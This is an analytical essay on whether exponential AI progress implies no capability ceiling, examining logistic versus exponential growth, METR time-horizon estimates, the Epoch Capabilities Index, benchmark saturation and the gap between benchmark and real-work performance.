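# Whether exponential AI progress means there is no ceiling, and how to tell a fixed tool from a self-changing system

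## What the no-ceiling argument says and what it would have to show

The common form of the no-ceiling argument is that older software improved for some years and then stopped, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) keeps improving exponentially and will therefore improve without limit. A ceiling here is a level that a stated measure of capability cannot pass under stated conditions. Large investments already depend on some form of the argument. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) described the AI boom as a series of bets on exponential growth, backed by trillions of dollars. Sceptics fear that AI will "hit a wall", and their claim deserves the same scrutiny.

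### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Older tools improved for a while and then levelled off.
2. They levelled off because each was a fixed device that turned the same input into the same output, and only people could make it better.
3. The capability of AI grows exponentially.
4. AI improves itself, so its progress does not have to wait for people.
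5. Therefore AI has no ceiling.

Public figures tend to assert parts of this argument and leave listeners to infer the rest. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, drew almost exactly this contrast between old and new tools in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). He said earlier technology needed human capital to make it better, "while now one needs only infrastructure capital". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes the premises about exponential growth and self-improvement in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do, and adds that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next generation of AI.

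Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because growth can be exponential and self-driven and still end. Bacteria in a flask of broth reproduce unaided and double at a steady rate, but the colony stops growing when the sugar runs out. The argument needs a further premise that nothing the growth depends on will run short. Infrastructure capital, which Desai mentions, is one thing that could.

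### Exponential and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time. Axios glossed it as "number keeps going up faster", which is too loose because it also fits the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. They rise by more at each step, but the factor from one to the next shrinks from 4 to 2.25 to about 1.8. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time. If it doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five.

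A logistic curve, or S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as it nears an upper limit and levels off there. It increases by the most per unit of time at its inflection point, which is at half the upper limit. The table shows two invented quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential growth | Logistic growth, upper limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
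| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

The columns are nearly the same for six periods. Around the tenth, the logistic quantity passes its inflection point. It is then growing by more per period than ever before, but it will never double again.

It also matters what is growing. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has pointed to the computing power that goes into the largest models. *La reflexión de Mustafa Suleyman, jefe de la IA de Microsoft*, on the Spanish news site OKdiario, reports his figures as about 10^14 operations when he began working on AI in 2010 and more than 10^26 now. That is a trillionfold increase in sixteen years, or one doubling about every five months. But computing power is an input, and how much capability developers get from it is a separate matter.

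Scaling laws are the finding that AI models get predictably better as developers add computing power and data. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic describe this finding in opposite terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power rises. Logarithms and exponentials are inverse functions, so the two descriptions cannot both be right on a single scale of capability. On particular tests, Amodei agrees with Altman. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that other companies had found scores on mathematics contests to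 be "log-linear" in the length of training, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks.

If Altman's version holds, each tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step of intelligence, so exponentially growing resources produce linear progress. If computing power stands for all the resources, the rise from 10^14 to 10^26 added twelve steps, and the next twelve would require 10^38. Whether the resulting capability is called exponential depends on the unit. Two common measures are time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a given probability) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many tests). The same progress can curve upwards on one and follow a straight line on the other.

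### Training, use and the two meanings of "it improved"

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it processes text. Training sets these weights, which start out random. During pretraining, a program adjusts them over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) until the model predicts text well. During post-training, developers refine the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to math and coding problems.

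Developers ordinarily freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so using the model doesn't change them. A model can still pick up a pattern from the text it is given, and Amodei told Patel that models are "very good at learning and adapting within that context". But because the weights stay the same, the next conversation starts from the same place unless the software around the model has saved some notes.

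So it helps to distinguish a version from a product line. A version is one release of a program or model, with its code and weights unchanged. A product line is the series of versions that people, with or without AI, produce over the years. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows the difference. Within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back its predecessor, GPT-4o, according to *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport. They could ask for GPT-4o back because it had not turned into GPT-5. OpenAI had built another model and replaced the old one with it.

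The no-ceiling argument tends to call older tools fixed based on a single version, but call AI self-improving based on a whole product line. A copy of a 1997 spreadsheet program has not improved since its release, but neither has a stored copy of GPT-3, and spreadsheet programs as a line kept changing for decades. A fair comparison would use single versions of both or product lines of both.

### Three claims that share one sentence

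"AI has no ceiling" can express at least three claims, and speakers slide between them without notice.

Taken literally, the no-ceiling claim is that capability can rise for ever. No chart can establish this, because every chart covers a finite period and progress may reach a limit soon after it ends. A defender would need a theoretical argument that no resource, law of physics or theorem ever limits capability. The claim is plainly false for some tasks. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and more intelligence can't improve on that. A defender therefore has to at least name a measure of capability that has no maximum.

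Many people who say "no ceiling" mean only that no ceiling is in sight. This not-in-sight claim is about a limited period, such as the next three years, and evidence can bear on it. Someone who makes it has to show that growth on a sound measure has not slowed, and that the data are good enough to reveal a slowdown if one had begun. They also have to check that there is enough of what the growth consumes to last through the period.

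The named-level claim is that any ceiling lies above some stated level, such as that of the best human experts in a given field. It is the only one of the claims that a test can settle outright. Once a system performs at that level under fair conditions, we know without extrapolating that the ceiling is at least that high. Until then, the claim can be supported by an argument from existence. A reader commenting on Newport's post argued that human brains run on "algorithms and science, not magic", and that humans invented language, science and a world economy from scratch, so it must be possible for AI to do as much. That seems a strong reason to think that physics permits human-level AI, but it gives no reason to think that today's methods will get there, or by when.

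Saying that AI will pass a named level doesn't imply that it will improve without limit, or the reverse. AI could level off a little above the best human experts, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Or it could improve forever, but so slowly that it passes no level anyone cares about this century.

Most practical decisions depend on the named-level claim. An accountant deciding whether to retrain wants to know if AI will do her work as well as she does, and roughly when. It makes no difference to her whether the ceiling is slightly above that point or doesn't exist. Lawmakers are in a similar position. In his June essay, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. These tests measure what a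 model can do, so a regulator can use them without any view on the ultimate limits of intelligence. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to slow down to gain time "before models reach critical levels of capability".

Amodei's critics reason the same way. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days before applying a new frontier model to research on making AI more capable falls far short of what is needed. He and Amodei disagree about how close the dangerous level may be and how much to slow down, but neither argument requires the ceiling to be infinitely high.

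Investors are a partial exception because they also have to get the date right. Amodei spends less on computing power than his own forecasts might suggest because, according to Fortune (2026), he thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

### Four kinds of ceiling

People who say that AI is approaching a ceiling, or that it is not, may have quite different obstacles in mind.

A measure of progress can have a ceiling. An exam with 100 marks cannot measure improvement beyond 100, however much the candidates learn. When a curve flattens near full marks, the flattening is due to the exam's maximum score, and a harder exam may show that the same systems are still improving.

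A method can also reach its limits. Newport says the large gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining bigger models on more text, and that some time after GPT-4 the companies found that this brought diminishing returns. They turned to post-training, which improves models on specific kinds of task and, he argues, no longer delivers the broad leaps of earlier years. Amodei disputes this account. He told Patel that pretraining was still giving gains and that training with rewards was scaling in the same way. Even when a method does reach its limits, another may replace it, and the product line continues. Glenn Lockwood, commenting on Amodei's essay of January 2026, is suspicious of this argument. He notes that progress is jagged close up and smooth only from a distance, and he compares the smooth reading to the way people reinterpreted Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors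 on a chip) so that it would still hold. His warning is fair, because if every new method counts as a continuation of the old trend, no method's failure can ever count against the trend. The remedy is to choose the measure in advance and keep it the same when the methods change.

AI progress also depends on money, electricity, chips and data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages were limiting how fast AI could scale: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow." Such a shortage slows growth but doesn't set a ceiling, because factories can expand. Money may be harder to expand. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, to between 9 and 10 billion dollars in 2025, but Amodei told Patel that this growth "can't go on forever"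 because "the GDP is only so large".

Physics and mathematics set the last kind of ceiling, which more spending cannot raise. Computers need energy and give off heat, signals travel no faster than light, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. On many measures, limits like these are enough to refute the claim that progress has no ceiling, but they may be so far above human ability that they don't affect any decision this century.

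### Who claims what

No prominent optimist says outright that AI progress has no limit, though Altman comes closest. He writes in *Three Observations* that developers can apparently keep buying "continuous and predictable gains" however much they spend. His formula is logarithmic, and a logarithm has no upper bound, so intelligence would have no ceiling as long as spending had none. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition, because each further step costs ten times as much as the last. Altman's partial answer, which Willison also quotes, is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A constant budget could then keep buying gains for as long as prices kept falling. His older essay *The Intelligence Age*, which Lockwood quotes, went further in tone. In it he wrote that humanity had found an algorithm that could "truly learn any distribution of data"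 and that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days". The first statement is about what a method can learn, and the second is a hedged claim about reaching a named level of AI.

Suleyman makes two of the claims. His 2026 essay in *MIT Technology Review* argues that AI is not about to hit a wall, which supports the not-in-sight claim. The evidence that OKdiario reports from it concerns inputs and hardware. He writes that leading laboratories multiply their computing capacity about fourfold a year, and that a job that took eight processors 167 minutes in 2020 now takes under four minutes. These are good reasons to expect more computation, but they don't establish what it will achieve. He also acknowledges that inputs are scarce, and in a post that appears in Indulge Express' *CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2026), he expects demand to "wildly outstrip supply" for at least the next couple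 of years. He made a named-level claim with a deadline to the *Financial Times*. UTS (2026), a critical piece from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that in February he predicted AI would absorb white-collar work, including that of lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. That window closes between February and August 2027, so this forecast, unlike most in the debate, can soon be checked.

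Amodei's claims are nearly all about specific levels of ability, and he attaches conditions to them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that if the exponential continues, "which is not certain", AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" in a few years. He defines that level as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He told Patel that he was 90% confident of such a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. By "the end of the exponential", he seems to mean the point at which AI reaches that level, not a plateau. In his newest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026),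 he writes that AI is already surpassing humans "in domain after domain". In The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says that colleagues expected the pace to break every year and that it held every year, but that this does not guarantee it will continue.

On the other side, Newport asked in August 2025 whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that one method had faltered and that its replacement was narrower. That contradicts the not-in-sight claim for the near term, but "for a while" leaves the distant future open. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He also told Newport that he did not hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to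 them than those of 2024. His remark is evidence about usefulness at one moment, from the people a critic happens to hear from, and not about permanent limits. Later reports count against a pause. Das reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved a decades-old problem in advanced mathematics within hours, and Amodei wrote that month that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei sells the product, so his word alone should not settle the question.

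### The order of checks

The order below puts the cheap checks first, because a claim often fails before the hard questions about self-improvement come up.

1. Decide which claim is on the table: unlimited, not-in-sight or named-level. Write down the measure and, where they apply, the level and the date.
2. Find out what the chart behind the claim measures. Spending, revenue, test scores and finished work are different things, and some scales have a top.
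3. Ask whether the data could tell an exponential from the lower half of an S-curve.
4. Compare AI with earlier technologies, version with version and line with line.
5. Work out which input runs short first, and roughly when.
6. Establish what, if anything, the system's own operation lastingly changes: its saved notes, its code, its weights or its successor.
7. If AI does help to build better AI, the loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement, ask whether each round makes the next one easier or harder.

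## What the capability charts measure

Charts of AI progress may plot percentage scores, time horizons or index points. The same models can form a straight line on one scale, an exponential on another and an S-curve on a third.

### One ability on three scales

In a hypothetical series of models, ability rises in a straight line, by two units a year. Each unit doubles the odds of success on any task, where odds are the number of successes per failure (80% success means odds of 4). Each doubling of a task's length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, halves the odds. A model with ability a then has odds of 2^a / t on a task of t minutes. The table shows how this series performs on a test made up entirely of 64-minute tasks.

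| Year | Ability | Log-odds on the test (base 2) | Score on the test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 1.5% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | 5.9% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 20% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 50% | 64 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 94.1% | 17 hours |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 98.5% | 68 hours |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here in base 2, so they rise by one each time the odds double. On that scale, progress is a straight line. The percentage score follows an S-curve. It gains 30 points in the third year and again in the fourth, but only about 4 in the sixth, because no model can score more than 100%. The time horizon grows exponentially, quadrupling every year.

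Ability in this example grows at a constant rate, yet the percentage score flattens and the task-length horizon grows faster and faster. So a flat top on a percentage chart is no evidence of a ceiling on ability, and exponential growth in task length doesn't establish exponential growth in ability.

The test would also be poor at revealing a real ceiling, because a few faulty questions are enough to hide the difference between ability that has stopped rising and ability that hasn't. The score would stay at 94.1% if ability stopped rising for good in year 5, but would reach 98.5% in year 6 and 99.6% in year 7 if ability kept rising.

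Ability has no natural unit, so no single column shows the true shape of progress. If ability is defined as the time horizon itself, it grows exponentially on the same facts. This partly reconciles Altman, who says intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, with Amodei, who says it rises exponentially. Both could be describing this series, if Altman means something like log-odds and Amodei means something like task length. The sensible unit depends on the question. An employer who wants to hand over longer stretches of work cares about hours, while someone who runs a million short transactions a day cares about the error rate. For the second person, raising the success rate from 94.1% to 98.5% is a large improvement because it removes about three quarters of the failures.

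### Exam scores, old and new

Some people fit exponentials to percentage scores, even though these scores cannot exceed 100%. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four charts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, offered as evidence of exponential progress, all with scales from 0% to 100%. On GDPval, which measures how often AI's work beats that of human experts, Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% around 21 April.

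Another chart covers GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which scores had climbed from about 12% to about 94%. The eight most recent models all fell below the fitted exponential. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* concludes that the chart, taken at face value, is evidence of logistic, slowing improvement in AI. That is right about the scores, but it doesn't follow for the models' ability, because scores in the invented series above slow in the same way even though ability doesn't. GPQA Diamond is close to saturated, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that the test barely separates them.

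New tests mislead in the opposite direction. In the first two years of the invented series, the score rises from 1.5% to 5.9% to 20%, more than tripling each year, and anyone who fitted a curve to those scores would pick an exponential. Test designers usually want questions that current models fail, so a new test tends to start in this part of the curve. The same models can therefore show explosive progress on a new test and a plateau on an old one.

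Scores can also rise because developers spend more on each attempt, so a chart of the best score by date combines the effects of better models and higher spending. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, another of Mollick's four, GPT-5.4 led at its highest effort setting, at a cost of $8.08 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 came second at $5.07, while Gemini 3 Pro scored notably lower and cost $1.27.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

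The best-known chart with no upper limit on its scale comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. METR expresses a model's ability in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, explains how the estimate works and reanalyses the data behind it.

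METR begins with a suite of tasks, which in the version called Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). Each task consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR recruits software engineers and times their attempts, typically about four per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow engineer than an ordinary average is. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

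Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times without help, and the scoring program records success or failure. METR fits a curve to these results for each model, with p as the probability of success and t as the task's length in human minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, α is the model's strength and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. This is the rule from the invented example, with α and β fitted to the data. At the 50% time horizon, p is one half and the log-odds are zero, so log₂ t equals α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

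The 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon is 2^(1.39/β), so the ratio depends only on how steep the curve is. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones, but individual models can differ a lot from that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, almost eleven times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so the 80% chart alone would have shown hardly any progress.

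The last step is to plot each horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

The method ignores how long the model takes, so a horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. To a large extent, a model at its 50% horizon succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on every four-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard fit would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

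### The series up to early 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The table adds The Decoder's figure for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
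| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) moved to the larger suite in January, the horizon still doubled every 196 days over the full series, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. Growth has been faster with recent models. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or one doubling every 4.7 months.

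But the last point in the table is very uncertain. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-4 is 5.6 months with the lower figure and 3.5 months with the higher one. For the half-year since GPT-5 alone, the doubling time could be anywhere from eight months to six weeks.

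The noise comes from the task suite. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would need for the very long ones. In a progress report on February 2026, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". Saturation can therefore also affect an unbounded scale like the time horizon, because the tasks used to measure it went up to only about 30 hours.

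METR's choice of scale explains why steady progress looks exponential on its chart, but not why progress was steady. Some critics think the straight line comes from the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic relation, any new model that solves one more task is almost bound to continue the trend. The formula does convert extra successes into multiples of time, but it doesn't determine when those successes arrive. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in the fit, so the steady pace over the years is a finding about the models.

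A time horizon can become infinite while ability remains finite. The fitted curve always falls below 50% at some task length, but a real system's success rate might not. If an AI could do every kind of work that people do and catch its own mistakes along the way, it might succeed more than half the time however long the task. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says there is "a good argument" that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, and that the horizon would therefore at some point grow faster than exponentially. The horizon on the chart would then rise without limit, but because task length is measured in human working time, this would mean only that the AI had caught up with people at long tasks.

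### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the missing unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), like METR's method, draws on item-response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat papers of different difficulty. The theory gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. METR ties the resulting scale to how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI doesn't tie its scale to anything outside the tests, which lets it combine many benchmarks into one number. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this makes the index harder to interpret.

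The zero and the size of the unit on this kind of scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. A rise from 100 to 150 is therefore not a 50% improvement, just as a room that goes from 10 to 15 degrees does not become 50% warmer. It makes sense to ask whether the ECI is gaining more points per year than before, but not whether it is growing by a constant percentage.

The technologist Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. If this rule of thumb holds, a steady climb on the ECI and exponential growth in task length are the same progress in different units, as in the invented example. Nguyen and Fithian found an even closer match within METR's own data. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and then rescaled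 the result to fit METR's chart. The R² was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit. METR's exponential is therefore almost indistinguishable from a plot of ability rising in a straight line.

### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Over most of the range, difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but it hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

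The same proportional increase in task length can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. METR's chart gives the same height to an increase from 3 minutes to 30 as to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold, but the first was much easier. Most of the tenfold gain between GPT-4 and o1 falls in that easier range.

A more flexible curve will always fit its own data more closely, so the two statisticians who used one also tested their models on tasks they had held back. Their models did better than METR's approach on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new estimates are nearly the same. The overall rise remains, but the reanalysis weakens any argument that depends on small changes of slope in the middle of the chart.

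Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay roughly straight beyond the present range. If difficulty barely increases between, say, one week and one month, a modest improvement in ability will move horizons from one to the other. If it increases sharply, horizons will stall while ability keeps rising.

Outside software, how long a task takes people can be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it. The same paper cites METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on video understanding, where the two had little relationship, and a later study of economically relevant tasks with a similar result. A twelve-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't imply a twelve-hour horizon in law or nursing.

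### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR extended the range with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The report gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, close to the recent pace and well below the seven months in the original paper.

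The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another exercise, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Post-training may partly explain this. Correct answers are easy to reward in mathematics and coding, where a program can check them, but success is much harder to reward when it is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

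Judgment may still be improving despite these results. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". A count of useful evaluations would miss that change because the count was zero. A demanding pass mark hides progress at the bottom of a scale, much as saturation hides it at the top. Still, two verbal grades a year apart are far too little to establish a growth rate, let alone an exponential one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

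People who argue that AI has no ceiling usually take the exponential trend from tasks that a program can check and apply it to AI in general. The November results support exponential progress on those tasks, but for work that depends on judgment they show improvement at an unknown rate from a low starting point.

### Horizons on real work

Companies have begun to publish how often AI completes the work their own staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported estimated success rates for its agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

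Here too, the comparison between the two groups depends on the scale. Their success rates rose almost equally in percentage points, by 23 and 22, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. On either scale, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If researchers gave the agents similar work in both months, the length of task on which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

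Task type mattered as well as length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A single horizon averages over these differences, so it would shift if researchers tested the same agents on more monitoring tasks and fewer coding tasks.

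Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do, using OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He puts the real-work horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He then applies the five-point rule to ECI scores to estimate the horizons METR's benchmark would give. These estimates are 33 times as long as the real-work horizon for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine and six hours.

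The gap is large enough to matter, but several things complicate the comparison. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from ECI scores rather than measured. Naam adjusted OpenAI's real-work figure upward to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 80% success threshold also makes the real-work figures look especially small, since OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours.

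Failures unrelated to task length lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are unclear or a tool is broken. To reach 80% overall, a model must then succeed on 94% of the rest, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Under the rule in the invented example, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a third. Naam was right to adjust for such failures, but how much to adjust is a matter of judgment.

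METR had given reasons to expect a gap long before these data appeared. One is that the people it timed were skilled programmers who did not necessarily know the particular field or code. A specialist can be much faster, by as much as ten times according to Naam. If the companies' estimates assume a specialist and METR's don't, the same task will have a shorter time in the companies' estimates. A full tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

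The tasks also differ from real work, in ways that METR itself has listed and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program has to be able to score them, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. They involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, they seldom require using a scarce resource sparingly, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR added in a January note that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration. The original paper had already reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks.

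Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The criticism is strong on that question, but it would go too far to say that the chart measures nothing. Across METR's software tasks as a whole, how long a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. However, if METR overestimated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, the growth rate would be too high, and long tasks are the ones for which it most often lacked measurements.

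The same distinction applies to the gap between the benchmark and real work. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months and grow just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show rapid improvement at lower success rates. Both findings can be true if agents are learning to complete more long tasks while still failing too many short ones. The evidence also comes from few companies. Anthropic has not published comparable detail, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

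### A checklist for any capability chart

1. Read the vertical axis. If it has a maximum, ignore any exponential that runs through it and don't treat flattening near the top as a ceiling on ability.
2. Check whether the axis is logarithmic. A straight line there means growth by a constant factor.
3. Ask what one unit is worth. Twice the task length, five index points and ten percentage points may each mean something different at different places on the same chart.
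4. Look up the success rate behind the headline. A horizon at 50% can be ten times as long as one at 80%.
5. Find the hardest tasks in the test and see how many of them the newest model fails. If it fails only a few, expect a wide margin of error.
6. Compare the cost per attempt for old and new models.
7. Check who supplied the human times or scores, and whether they measured or guessed them.
8. Compare the tasks with the work you care about, especially if that work involves other people, unclear goals or results that no program can check.

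## Whether the data can show or exclude a ceiling

An exponential trend on a capability chart is equally consistent with no ceiling and a distant one. The logistic growth equation gives the expected gap between unlimited exponential growth and growth toward a ceiling at any moment. For most of the curve, that gap is smaller than the measurement error.

### What a distant ceiling does to growth today

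A logistic curve follows the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

where x is the present level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the very start, when x is tiny compared with K. Dividing by x gives the proportional growth rate, r(1 − x/K). At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate. At half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, it runs at 50%. The current doubling time is the initial doubling time divided by (1 − x/K).

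Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the horizon initially doubled every 4 months. If the ceiling is 100 hours, then 1 − x/K is 0.88 and the doubling time has lengthened to 4/0.88, or about 4.5 months. If the ceiling is a million hours, roughly 500 years of full-time work, the doubling time is still 4.0 months. The table shows the past and future of several such curves, all at 12 hours today.

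| Ceiling K | Horizon 12 months ago | Doubling time today | Horizon in 12 months | Horizon in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.7 hours | 8.0 months | 21 hours | 24 hours |
| 100 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.5 months | 52 hours | 90 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.0 months | 89 hours | 437 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.0 months | 96 hours | 767 hours |
| None | 1.5 hours | 4.0 months | 96 hours | 768 hours |

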